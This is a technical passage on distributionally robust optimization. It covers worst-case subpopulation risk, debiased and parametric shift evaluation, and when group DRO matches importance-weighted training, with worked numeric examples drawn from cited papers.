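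*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) illustrates the difference with a line fitted through the origin under absolute loss. In the data, 85% of inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the label is the input plus standard normal noise. The other 15% lie between −1 and 0, and the label is exactly |x|. A line with slope 1 has a mean loss of 0.83. Its mean loss is 1.16 over the worst 15% of inputs, but about 1.9 over the worst 15% of input–label pairs. Roughly three quarters of those pairs come from the first group, where the line is already right and the errors are only noise, so joint DRO puts most of its weight on errors that no model can remove.

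### Learning from one label per input

The worst case is hard to estimate because μ(x), the average loss over the labels that could have occurred with x, is never observed. Each training example gives the loss for only one of those labels.

If annotators can label each input m times, the analyst can average the m losses at each input and put the averages into the dual. The noise left in the averages pushes the estimate up. With one label per input, the procedure is the same as joint DRO. For example, with coin-flip labels, a cap of 2 and unlimited inputs, the true value is 0.5, but the estimate is 1.0 for one label per input, 0.69 for four and 0.54 for 100. For n inputs and losses up to M, Duchi and colleagues bound the error by a term of order BM/√min(m, n).

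A patient or a loan applicant can't be relabelled, so the method has to borrow information from similar inputs. Duchi and colleagues assume that the loss and the conditional risk change at no more than a rate L as the input changes. They start from the identity

E[(μ(X) − η)+] = sup over h of E[h(X)(ℓ − η)]

where h takes values between 0 and 1. The best h is 1 where μ exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side needs only observed losses, but if every input in the sample is different, an unrestricted h can follow the noise in each label, which brings back the joint objective.

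They therefore require h to be smooth. The best h for the mean of (μ − η)+ jumps from 0 to 1, so they also replace the mean with the p-norm, which is the p-th root of the mean of (μ − η)+ raised to the power p, for p between 1 and 2. The p-norm is never smaller than the mean, so the objective is still an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The best h for the p-norm is proportional to (μ − η)+ raised to the power p − 1, which varies smoothly.

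On a sample, the dual of this problem adds one variable for each ordered pair of examples. These variables transfer loss from one example to another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. A single high loss among low ones therefore averages out, while a cluster of high losses remains. Setting L to infinity gives joint DRO, and setting it to 0 gives ERM. The problem is convex if the loss is convex, but 10,000 examples require 100 million extra variables.

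The guarantee is weak when there are many input variables. With d of them, the fitted model's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest value of the p-norm objective by at most order n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)). For p = 2 and d = 10, halving this bound takes 2,048 times as much data. The theory gives a better guarantee against underestimating the worst case, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. With high probability, the estimate for a fixed model is too low by at most order n^(−1/4), for any d.

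In simulations based on the line-fitting problem, input-only DRO performed better than the slow rate suggests. Duchi and colleagues trained models to protect the worst 30% of inputs and tested them on the worst 5%. With up to 10 input variables, 500 examples were enough for input-only DRO to do substantially better than ERM and joint DRO, but with 50 variables it took more than 1,000. When they varied the size of the test group, input-only DRO's loss stayed within 1.2 times that of the best possible model. However, they tuned the smoothness parameter on 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 labels each, which the method is meant to do without. Input-only DRO still did better than joint DRO when that parameter varied over several orders of magnitude.

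The assumption that the label distribution at each input stays fixed can fail if a hidden variable, such as income, affects the label and also shifts. If the hidden variable changes the conditional risk by at most 0.05, the worst-case risk rises by at most 0.05. Duchi and colleagues build an allowance for this change into training. As the allowance grows, their method moves from DRO over inputs alone to DRO over inputs and labels jointly.

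### Evaluating a fixed model with a debiased estimate

Evaluating a finished model is easier, because the analyst estimates its conditional risk only once. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) let the user choose which attributes define the subpopulations. For a dataset used to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest protecting every subpopulation at least as large as the smallest racial group aged 50 or over, which makes up 5% of patients.

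The obvious approach is to train a second model μ̂ to predict the loss from the chosen attributes, and put its predictions into the CVaR dual. Errors in μ̂ directly affect this plug-in estimate. If the predictions for the worst inputs are 0.1 too low, the estimate is also 0.1 too low.

A debiased estimate adds a correction from the observed losses. With h = 1 for cases whose predicted loss is at least the threshold η̂, and h = 0 for the rest, it is

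η̂ + B · average of [ (μ̂ − η̂)+ + h (ℓ − μ̂) ]

Since (μ̂ − η̂)+ equals h(μ̂ − η̂), the predictions cancel and leave η̂ + B · the average of h(ℓ − η̂). If h selects exactly a share 1/B of the cases, η̂ cancels too, and the estimate is the mean observed loss of the selected cases. The estimate then uses μ̂ only to select the worst cases.

Suppose four different inputs have model A's losses as their conditional risks, and μ̂ predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. With B = 2, the plug-in estimate is 0.55. The debiased estimate is the average of the real losses of cases 3 and 4, which is 0.65 and exact. If μ̂ also ranked case 2 above case 3, the debiased estimate would be 0.60, only 0.05 lower, because the two cases have similar losses.

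This is why errors in μ̂ affect the estimate only at second order. If μ̂ is off by at most e, the selection is wrong only for inputs whose conditional risk is within about e of the threshold. When the conditional risks are spread smoothly, the share of such inputs is roughly proportional to e. Each one adds at most about e to the error, so the total error is proportional to e². An error of n^(−1/3) in μ̂ then adds only about n^(−2/3), which is less than the usual sampling error of 1/√n. Li and colleagues prove that the 1/√n rate is possible with a μ̂ that converges this slowly. The doubly robust estimate in the previous section relies on a similar cancellation.

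The estimate can still be far too low if μ̂ is poor. Any selection based on the chosen attributes is one of the subpopulations in the set, so its mean loss on held-out data is, on average, at most the true worst case. If μ̂ had no predictive value, the selection would be random and the estimate would be close to the ordinary mean.

Recent work applies the same technique to related problems. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses it to find the subgroups for which a model loses accuracy after a shift, and requires only that the product of its fitted models' errors be small compared with 1/√n. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) uses debiasing for the quantities that a clinical trial can identify. It uses the worst case only for the dependence between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, which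 no trial can identify.

### Shifts in one part of the process

An input-only set can still be too broad. A hospital may order more blood tests without its patients being any older, but a set that lets every input shift also allows the patients' ages to change. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, therefore ask the user to name some variables whose distribution stays fixed and others whose conditional distribution given the fixed ones may shift. The density ratio may depend on both groups of variables, but it must average 1 at every value of the fixed variables. In the dual, the single threshold η becomes a function of the fixed variables, and the analyst estimates this function by quantile regression.

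The debiased formula otherwise stays the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues split the data into parts, fit μ̂ and η̂ on all but one part, evaluate the formula on the held-out part, and repeat this for each part. They state that if the errors in both μ̂ and η̂ shrink faster than n^(−1/3), the estimate has approximately normal error of order 1/√n, which gives confidence intervals. They warn that a heavily regularised μ̂ may smooth out high losses in rare regions, so the estimate can be too low for small subpopulations.

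Li and colleagues dispute that this estimator is debiased and report important errors in the proof. But the correction term has the same form in both papers when there are no fixed variables. The argument above also supports the claim that the error is second-order, as long as few inputs have a conditional risk very close to the threshold.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They allowed the ordering of a laboratory test to change, but held demographics and disease status fixed. Using 10,000 patients from one hospital, they estimated the model's accuracy on the worst subpopulations of various sizes. The hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients. A second hospital, with similar patients, ordered it for 23%, which was also the rate in the worst 39% of the first hospital's patients. The model's actual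 accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimated worst case for that 39%. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the subpopulation's size.

### Parametric shifts

The worst case can be implausible even when only some variables may shift. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. For any subpopulation share below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

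They instead describe a shift by a few numbers δ that change a conditional distribution, and limit the length of the vector δ. For a yes-or-no decision such as ordering a test, δ can be an amount added to the log-odds. If the training log-odds are a(z) for patients with characteristics z, and o is 1 for a tested patient and 0 otherwise, the density ratio is

w = exp(δo) · (1 + exp(a(z))) / (1 + exp(a(z) + δ))

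For the healthy patients above, a = −1. Setting δ = 1 raises their testing rate from 27% to 50%, so the ratio is 1.86 for tested patients and 0.68 for untested ones. If several conditional distributions shift, their ratios multiply. The analyst needs to model only the distributions that shift. Each must belong to an exponential family, as the normal distribution and every distribution of a yes-or-no variable do.

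One could weight the losses by this ratio and search for the δ that gives the highest average. But the weighted average can have many local maxima as a function of δ, and finding the highest is NP-hard in general. The variance is also a problem. In one example of Thams and colleagues, it grows like δ² exp(δ²). They therefore approximate the risk near the training distribution by a quadratic:

risk under δ ≈ E_P[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

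If δ is added directly to the log-odds of a single variable, g is the average covariance between the loss and that variable among cases with the same z. H is the corresponding covariance between the loss and the variable's squared deviation from its conditional mean. Both are averages under P, so the analyst can estimate them without density ratios. Efficient algorithms can maximise a quadratic over all δ up to a given length, even when it has several local maxima.

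Suppose the patients in cases 3 and 4 of the running example were tested and those in cases 1 and 2 were not, so half the patients were tested. Model A's risk is 0.65 on tested patients and 0.15 on untested ones. The quadratic reduces to 0.4 + 0.125δ because H is zero here.

| δ | Testing rate | True risk | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.516 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.590 | 0.650 |
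| 4 | 98% | 0.641 | 0.900 |

At δ = 4 the approximation exceeds 0.65, the highest risk that any change in testing could cause. For shifts of this simple kind, Thams and colleagues show that the error is at most half the squared length of δ times the largest change in H along the path from the training distribution to the shifted one. At δ = 1 the bound is about 0.023 and the actual error is 0.009. With real data, the analyst can't compute the bound from g and H alone, because it depends on covariances under the shifted distributions.

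In their main experiment, Thams and colleagues used artificial photographs of faces, so that they could generate new data under any shift they found. The model classified gender, and 31 parameters controlled how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred. Its accuracy was 91.2% without a shift. The table gives averages over 100 searches with the length of δ limited to 2.

| Search | Predicted accuracy under the shift it found | True accuracy under that shift |
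|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Direct maximisation of the weighted average | 82.1% | 88.9% |

The quadratic search found a more harmful shift than direct maximisation in 96% of the runs, and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. Direct maximisation also overstated the damage by almost 7 points, probably because it tended to pick shifts whose weighted average happened to be too high.

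### Using the order of an estimated ratio

A parametric set requires knowledge of the mechanism that shifts. The isotonic constraint that Gui and colleagues used in the wine example requires only an estimated density ratio that ranks the inputs correctly, meaning that the true ratio never decreases as the estimate increases.

Gui and colleagues prove that the analyst can move the constraint from the ratio to the loss. The analyst first replaces the losses with the closest non-decreasing sequence in mean squared distance, then solves the ordinary worst-case problem with these new values. Suppose the estimated ratio ranks the cases 1, 4, 2, 3, from lowest to highest. In that order, model A's losses are 0.1, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.3. The closest non-decreasing sequence averages the last three and gives 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. With B = 2, the worst-case risk is therefore 0.50, compared with 0.65 without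 the constraint. The ratio that achieves it is 0 for case 1 and 4/3 for the others. The adversary can't raise the weight of case 4 without also raising the weights of cases 2 and 3.

This averaging also deals with noisy labels, because it pools the losses of inputs with neighbouring ranks. If the ranking comes from a single number, such as an estimated ratio, the error of the estimated worst case is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. If the constraint requires the ratio to rise with each of d ≥ 2 input variables, the rate slows to n^(−1/d). Gui and colleagues construct an example where a shift in the inputs alone can't raise the risk, yet the increase estimated without any constraint stays above a positive constant however large the sample. The coin-flip labels at the start of this section have the same effect.

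They also ran simulations with 20 input variables in which the model for the ratio was misspecified. Prediction intervals weighted by the estimated ratio fell short of the 90% target, and more data for estimating the ratio didn't help. The isotonic method covered slightly more than 90%, with intervals about as wide as those based on the true ratio. KL-based DRO without the constraint gave much wider intervals, even when its radius was far smaller than the true divergence.

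### When the labels shift instead

All the input-based methods fail if the labels change in a way that the inputs don't explain. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) stress-tests this by adding increasingly large changes to the target outcomes while still evaluating under the assumption of covariate shift.

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, reverse the restriction. They bound the ratio for the label given the input between 1/Γ and Γ, and let the inputs shift almost freely. This suits surveys, where analysts can compare respondents' age and income with census figures but can't see whether anxious people were more likely to respond. At each input, the worst-case risk is

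(1/Γ) · mean loss + (1 − 1/Γ) · CVaR at level 1/(Γ + 1)

With coin-flip labels and Γ = 2, this is 0.75 at every input. To train a model, Sahoo and colleagues use the CVaR dual with a threshold that varies with the input, and they fit a second neural network to supply it.

A small example compares this set with a joint one. At one input the outcome is 4 with probability 2/3 and −4 otherwise, and at the other it is 10 with probability 2/3 and −10 otherwise. The table gives the best predictions under squared loss.

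| Set | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Label ratio bounded, Γ = 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Joint ratio bounded, Γ = 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
| Label ratio bounded, Γ = 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint ratio bounded, Γ = 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

If positive outcomes may be over-represented in the sample, both predictions should move towards zero. The joint set moves only the second prediction, because the largest errors all occur at that input, and at Γ = 1.5 this reverses the order of the two predictions. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) also cites experiments in which joint sets were more conservative than treating input and label shifts separately.

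In the June 2026 version of their paper, Sahoo and colleagues test the method on mental-health scores. They trained models on a large online survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%, then tested them on a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. Bounding the label ratio gave a lower loss on the telephone survey than bounding the joint ratio at every Γ they tried. As Γ increased, the loss on the telephone survey fell at first and then rose again.

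A sufficiently flexible model can minimise the worst-case risk at each input separately, so the best predictions don't depend on how common each input is in the test data. A linear model has to accept larger errors at some inputs to reduce errors at others. Sahoo and colleagues therefore multiply its robust loss by the density ratio of the inputs, which requires knowing or estimating the test inputs' distribution. In the survey experiment, this weighting improved the linear model slightly and made little difference to the neural network.

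## When do robust and importance-weighted training give the same model?

If an uncertainty set contains only one density ratio, DRO is importance weighting with that ratio. With a larger set, the DRO model also minimises an importance-weighted loss for some ratio in the set, provided the loss is convex in the model's parameters. An analyst who knew that ratio could train on weighted data and skip the worst-case search.

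### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

Write R(θ, w) for E_P[w ℓ], the risk of model θ under the ratio w. DRO chooses the model first and lets the adversary respond. The reversed problem fixes the ratio first and lets the model adapt to it:

max over w in W of min over θ of R(θ, w)

Statisticians call the distribution that solves this problem least favourable, because even a model trained for it has a high risk. Let w* be its density ratio. The reversed problem never has a higher value than DRO, since a model chosen after the ratio is known does at least as well as one chosen before.

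The two values are equal if the loss is continuous and convex in θ, and the set of models and W are both convex and compact. With finitely many parameters and cases, compact means closed and bounded. The risk is always linear in w, so the adversary's side needs no further condition. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this minimax theorem to prove the equivalence. Let V be the common value and θ* the robust model. Then

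V = min over θ of R(θ, w*) ≤ R(θ*, w*) ≤ max over w in W of R(θ*, w) = V

Both ends are V, so both inequalities are equalities. The first equality means that θ* minimises the weighted risk under w*, as we wanted. The second means that w* is a worst ratio for θ*. Such a pair is a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) warns that equal values do not guarantee an equilibrium, because the optimum on one side may not be attained. Compactness ensures that both optima are attained here.

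Caps, f-divergence balls and mixtures of groups all give convex sets. A list of separate ratios is not convex, but the analyst can add all their mixtures to the set without changing any model's worst-case risk, because the risk under a mixture is an average of the risks under the listed ratios and can't exceed the largest of them. The matching ratio may then be a mixture of several ratios on the list.

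### An example with two groups

Suppose the task is to predict a single number with low squared loss. The label is always 0 in group A, while the labels in group B average 1 and have a variance of 0.2. A prediction θ has a loss of θ² on group A and (θ − 1)² + 0.2 on group B. Between 0 and 1, raising θ increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This happens at θ = 0.6, where both losses are 0.36.

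Now give group B a weight of π and group A a weight of 1 − π. The weighted risk is

(1 − π)θ² + π[(θ − 1)² + 0.2]

The derivative of the weighted risk with respect to θ is 2(θ − π), so weighted training returns θ = π, and the lowest weighted risk is 1.2π − π². This minimum is highest at π = 0.6, where it equals 0.36. Weighted training therefore gives the same model as robust training when the weights are 0.4 for group A and 0.6 for group B.

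| Weight on group B | Prediction | Loss on A | Loss on B | Lowest weighted risk | Worst group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

If group A makes up 90% of the training data, the first row is ERM. The matching density ratios are 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for group A and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for group B. Weighting by inverse group frequency gives the second row, with ratios of 0.56 and 5, so it slightly underweights group B.

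Even when the weights are wrong, the last two columns bound the best possible worst-case risk. The lowest weighted risk never exceeds it, and the worst group loss is never below it. Training with equal weights shows that the best worst-case risk is between 0.35 and 0.45, so no other model can improve on the equal-weights model's worst-case risk by more than 0.10. These bounds don't require convexity, but training must find the true minimum of the weighted risk.

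### The weights come from solving the robust problem

The theorem guarantees that matching weights exist but does not give their values. Sagawa and colleagues note that finding them requires solving the reversed problem, so reweighting is no easier than DRO. Common choices such as inverse group frequency are heuristics. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, equal group weights came within 6 percentage points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on two image datasets but fell 13 points short on a text dataset.

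Finding the worst distribution for the current model does not give the weights either. At θ = 0.5, the worst distribution is group B alone, but training on it gives θ = 1, with a loss of 1.0 on group A. At the robust prediction, θ = 0.6, the two groups have equal losses, so every mixture of them is a worst distribution, but only training with the weights 0.4 and 0.6 gives θ = 0.6.

The matching weights also depend on the problem. If the labels in group B had a variance of 0.4 instead of 0.2, group B's weight would be 0.7. With a variance of 1 or more, it would receive all the weight. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, conclude that no training set is robust for every purpose. They also note the effect of noise described earlier. A group recorded with bad cameras, for example, can dominate the robust problem.

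Their remedy is to subtract a constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum. If each constant is the lowest loss achievable on that group alone, here 0 and 0.2, the robust prediction becomes 0.5 and the matching weights are equal. This choice of constants gives minimax regret.

Conversely, Słowik and Bottou prove that any model that minimises a weighted risk also solves the robust problem whose constants are its own group losses. A model that did better on this problem would have a lower loss on every group, and so a lower weighted risk. The ERM prediction of 0.1 is therefore the robust choice for someone who considers a loss of 0.01 on group A and 1.01 on group B equally acceptable. Anyone who chooses weights is implicitly deciding how much worse one group's results may be than another's.

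### The right weights can also give the wrong model

The theorem shows that the robust model minimises the weighted risk, but other models may minimise it too. Suppose the example uses absolute loss, and the label in group B is always 1. The losses on the two groups are then θ and 1 − θ for predictions between 0 and 1. The robust prediction is 0.5, and the matching weights are equal. With these weights, every prediction from 0 to 1 has a weighted risk of 0.5, so training could return θ = 0, which has a loss of 1 on group B.

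The problem disappears if the weighted risk has only one minimiser, as it does with squared loss in the two-group example. Thudi and Maddison (2024) show in *MixMax* that both squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities) have this property when the model can represent any bounded function. The best predictions are then unique, except on inputs that occur with probability zero.

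### With non-convex losses, there may be no right weights

Sagawa and colleagues construct a counterexample with two equally likely cases and one parameter between 0 and 1. The robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. A version with only three models shows how this can happen.

| Model | Loss on case 1 | Loss on case 2 | Worst loss |
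|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The first model's weighted risk equals the weight on case 2, and the third model's equals the weight on case 1. The weights sum to 1, so one of these risks is at most 0.5. The second model's weighted risk is always 0.6, so weighted training never selects it, although it is the robust choice.

Convexity is sufficient for the equivalence but not necessary. For example, models A and B from the first section form a class of two models, which is not convex. Weighting by (0, 0, 2, 2) still selects model B, as DRO does with a cap of 2.

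Without convexity, Słowik and Bottou prove a weaker result. At any local minimum of the robust objective, some weighted risk has zero gradient if there are finitely many groups and their losses are differentiable. Otherwise, moving the parameters in some direction would reduce every group's loss, and so the largest loss. They extend the result to infinite sets of groups under further conditions.

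The gradient can also be zero at a maximum. In one example, the two losses are tanh(1 + θ) and tanh(1 − θ), each with a small multiple of θ² added. The larger loss is smallest at θ = 0, where both are about 0.76. With equal weights, θ = 0 is a local maximum of the weighted risk, so training moves away from it until one loss is close to 1 and the other is close to −1.

Słowik and Bottou expect such cases to be rare in large neural networks, because the loss surface along the path of training is nearly flat in most directions and curves upwards in the rest. They call this a safe bet but do not test it. Even if they are right, their argument applies only near the robust solution, so it does not rule out Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample, where the weighted risk is lower elsewhere.

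### Randomising or averaging restores the equivalence

In the three-model example, an analyst can do better than the second model by choosing the first or third with probability ½ each, which gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both cases. With equal weights, the first and third models both have the lowest weighted risk, so the random choice also minimises it.

Agarwal and Zhang use this idea for minimax regret. The analyst chooses a probability distribution over models, and the adversary chooses one over a finite set of ratios. The expected regret is linear in both distributions, so the minimum and maximum can be swapped whatever the shape of the loss. Because the lowest achievable risk under each ratio does not depend on the chosen model, the analyst's side of the problem is ordinary weighted training, using the average of the ratios under the adversary's distribution.

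Their Proposition 11 states the equivalence for a single model, but this can fail without convexity. In the three-model example, each case has a model with zero loss, so regret equals loss. Of the three models, the second has the lowest worst-case regret, but no weights select it. The equivalence holds for the randomised solution, or for a single model when randomising does not lower the worst-case regret.

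Randomising also gives weaker protection, because it limits only the expected loss. If a hospital draws a model once, gets the first one, and uses it for every patient, its loss on case 2 is still 1.0.

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, turn the idea into a training procedure. Like Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm, it trains a new model on weighted data in each round, but it raises the weights of groups with high losses instead of ratios with high regret. After T rounds, it picks one of the T models at random. If there are m groups, losses lie between 0 and 1, and each round finds the model with the lowest weighted loss, then the expected loss on the worst group is at most the worst-group loss of the best single model plus √(2 ln m / T). With four groups, reducing the extra term to 0.05 takes about 1,100 rounds. If training only gets within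 a factor α of the lowest weighted loss, the best single model's worst-group loss is multiplied by α in the bound.

For losses that are convex in the prediction, such as squared loss and cross-entropy, averaging the T models' predictions does at least as well as picking a model at random. The average is a single fixed predictor with the same guarantee, even if the loss is non-convex in the parameters of a neural network, but it may lie outside the original class of models. Chen, Lucier and colleagues prove that finding a robust solution inside the original class is NP-hard in general, even when weighted training is exact.

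Thudi and Maddison avoid this difficulty by assuming a class flexible enough to represent any bounded function, which contains all such averages. Group DRO then amounts to training on the group mixture with the highest minimum risk. In the two-group example, the minimum risk is the variance of the labels in the mixture, 1.2π − π², which is largest when group B again has weight 0.6.

Their method, MixMax, estimates the weights before training the final model:

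1. Train a separate model on each group.
2. Combine the predictions of these models to approximate the best model for a given mixture. If the inputs have the same distribution in every group, the combination is an average that uses the mixture weights.
3. Adjust the weights to increase the combined model's loss on the mixture, and repeat from step 2. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the exact objective is concave in the weights, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum.
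4. Train a new model on the resulting mixture, or use the combined model directly.

If the groups have different input distributions, step 2 also requires estimating their densities, which brings the difficulties described earlier. In their 2024 experiments, Thudi and Maddison applied MixMax to XGBoost, which builds predictors from many decision trees. When the labels shifted moderately between groups, MixMax gave a relative increase in test accuracy of 2.3% to 5.9% over balancing the groups.

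### The group DRO algorithm searches for the weights during training

Training a large network hundreds of times is expensive, so Sagawa and colleagues update the weights and the model together. The algorithm starts with a weight q_g for each group g and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a group g at random and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η is a step size. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
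3. Take a gradient step to reduce the loss on the example, with the size of the step multiplied by q_g.

In an idealised version of the search on the two-group example, each round trains the model to its optimum and updates both weights using the exact group losses, with η = 1. The weight on group B starts at 0.50, rises to 0.55, 0.57 and 0.59, and approaches 0.6. The changes get smaller because the difference between the two losses gets smaller.

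Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which selected the group with the highest average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. If each round of the example trained only on the worst group, the prediction would keep swinging between 0 and 1. Gradual updates avoid this, and a pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues bound the error of the average of the parameters over T steps. Its expected worst-group risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most

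2m √( 10(D²G² + M² ln m) / T )

where m is the number of groups, D limits the length of the parameter vector, G the length of the gradient and M the loss. With two groups and all three limits equal to 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.05 takes about 108,000 steps. Halving the error takes four times as many.

The factor m appears because each step uses an example from only one group. To make the gradient correct on average, the proof multiplies that example's contribution by m, which also increases the noise. The number of examples needed for an error of ε therefore grows as m² ln m / ε². *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) reduces this to m ln m / ε² by drawing one example from every group at each step. With ten groups, this bound is a tenth as large.

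That bound still multiplies D²G², the part that depends on the model, by the number of groups m. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) cites a later method that avoids this multiplication. It needs about (D²G² + m ln m)/ε² examples, which matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

An imperfect adversary adds only a limited error to this kind of search. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, analyse an algorithm in which the adversary returns, in every round, a distribution whose risk is within δ of the worst case. The worst-case risk of the averaged model then exceeds the best possible by at most δ plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so the errors do not accumulate. Their proof is for sets based on optimal transport, but the argument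 needs only a loss that is convex in the model and a risk that is linear in the distribution, so it also applies to density-ratio sets.

None of these rates applies to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters. Słowik and Bottou argue that algorithms of this kind follow the gradient of a weighted risk and can therefore settle only at its minima. In their tanh example, raising the weight of the group with the higher loss eventually removes the minimum the model is in, and the model jumps to the other side of θ = 0 without ever settling at the robust solution. They conclude that running such an algorithm does not differ substantially in practice from minimising a well-chosen weighted risk. They recommend first training a separate model for each group, because DRO cannot produce an acceptable result for a group on which even a dedicated model performs badly.

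## Does reweighting change a network that fits all its training data?

Large neural networks can often fit every example in their training set. If training reduced all four losses in the running example to zero, the weighted loss would be zero under (1, 1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 2, 2) and every other density ratio. When losses can't be negative, such a model minimises the average loss, every importance-weighted loss and the worst-case loss over any uncertainty set.

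This holds only on the training sample. Two networks that both fit it perfectly can give different answers on new cases, especially in a group with few training examples. The objective has the same value for both, so which one training produces depends on the algorithm. An algorithm's tendency to reach particular solutions is called its implicit bias. Weights can therefore help only if they affect which perfect fit the algorithm reaches.

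### Why gradient descent can ignore the weights

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that assigns weights to the training examples at each iteration and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The weights can stay fixed, as in importance weighting, or change during training, as in most forms of DRO. ERM is the special case with equal weights.

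The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. The gradient of the loss on one example is its input vector multiplied by the prediction error, so every update adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. Reweighting the examples changes only these multiples, so the total change in the parameters is always a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such change fits every label, and any reweighting method that reaches zero training loss must produce it.

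Suppose a linear model has three parameters that start at zero, and the training set contains the input (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) with label 0. Infinitely many parameter vectors fit both examples, including (1, 0, 0). But gradient descent can only reach sums of multiples of the two inputs, and the only such sum that fits both examples is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), which is 2/3 of the first input minus 1/3 of the second. Giving the second example 100 times the weight changes the path gradient descent takes but not where it ends. On a new input (0, 0, 1), the trained model predicts 1/3 however the examples are weighted, whereas (1, 0, 0) would predict 0.

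To prove that the training loss reaches zero, Zhai and colleagues assume a small learning rate and weights that converge to positive values. The exact worst ratio under a cap can violate the assumption about weights because it gives the easiest cases zero weight. The span argument still applies if the training loss reaches zero anyway. With a KL penalty, the exponentially tilted weights become equal again as the losses approach zero.

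Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six handwritten digits from MNIST, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss and converged to the same parameters. This confirms the algebra, but the test is too small to show how practical networks behave.

Zhai and colleagues extend their result to very wide neural networks. The parameters of such a network barely move during training, so it stays close to a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the network's output at the starting point, and the span argument applies to those features. For squared loss, they prove that the outputs of a reweighted network and an ERM network with the same starting point eventually differ by at most order width^(−1/4) on any input of length at most 1. Halving this bound requires a network 16 times as wide.

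The theorem requires an output layer whose weights start at zero and a smooth activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU. Practical networks also learn new features during training, which the linear approximation leaves out. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not transfer to general networks.

An L2 penalty, which penalises large parameters or large changes in them, can restore the effect of reweighting, but only if it is strong enough to prevent a near-perfect fit. If the training loss falls below ε, a very wide reweighted network differs from unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. In the six-digit test, all three methods converged to the same point with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, but with a coefficient of 10 they reached different points and their training losses stayed above zero.

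### Classifiers and the fading effect of weights

The usual classification losses, such as logistic loss and cross-entropy, never quite reach zero. Once a classifier separates the training classes, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its scores. Let m be the margin of an example, meaning its score multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. For large margins the logistic loss is close to exp(−m), so a weight w has the same effect as a fixed reduction in the margin:

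w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 4.6, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. For linear classifiers, the direction of the parameter vector therefore converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That classifier depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed this explanation for importance weighting in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Zhai and colleagues extended it to weights that change during training but stay above zero.

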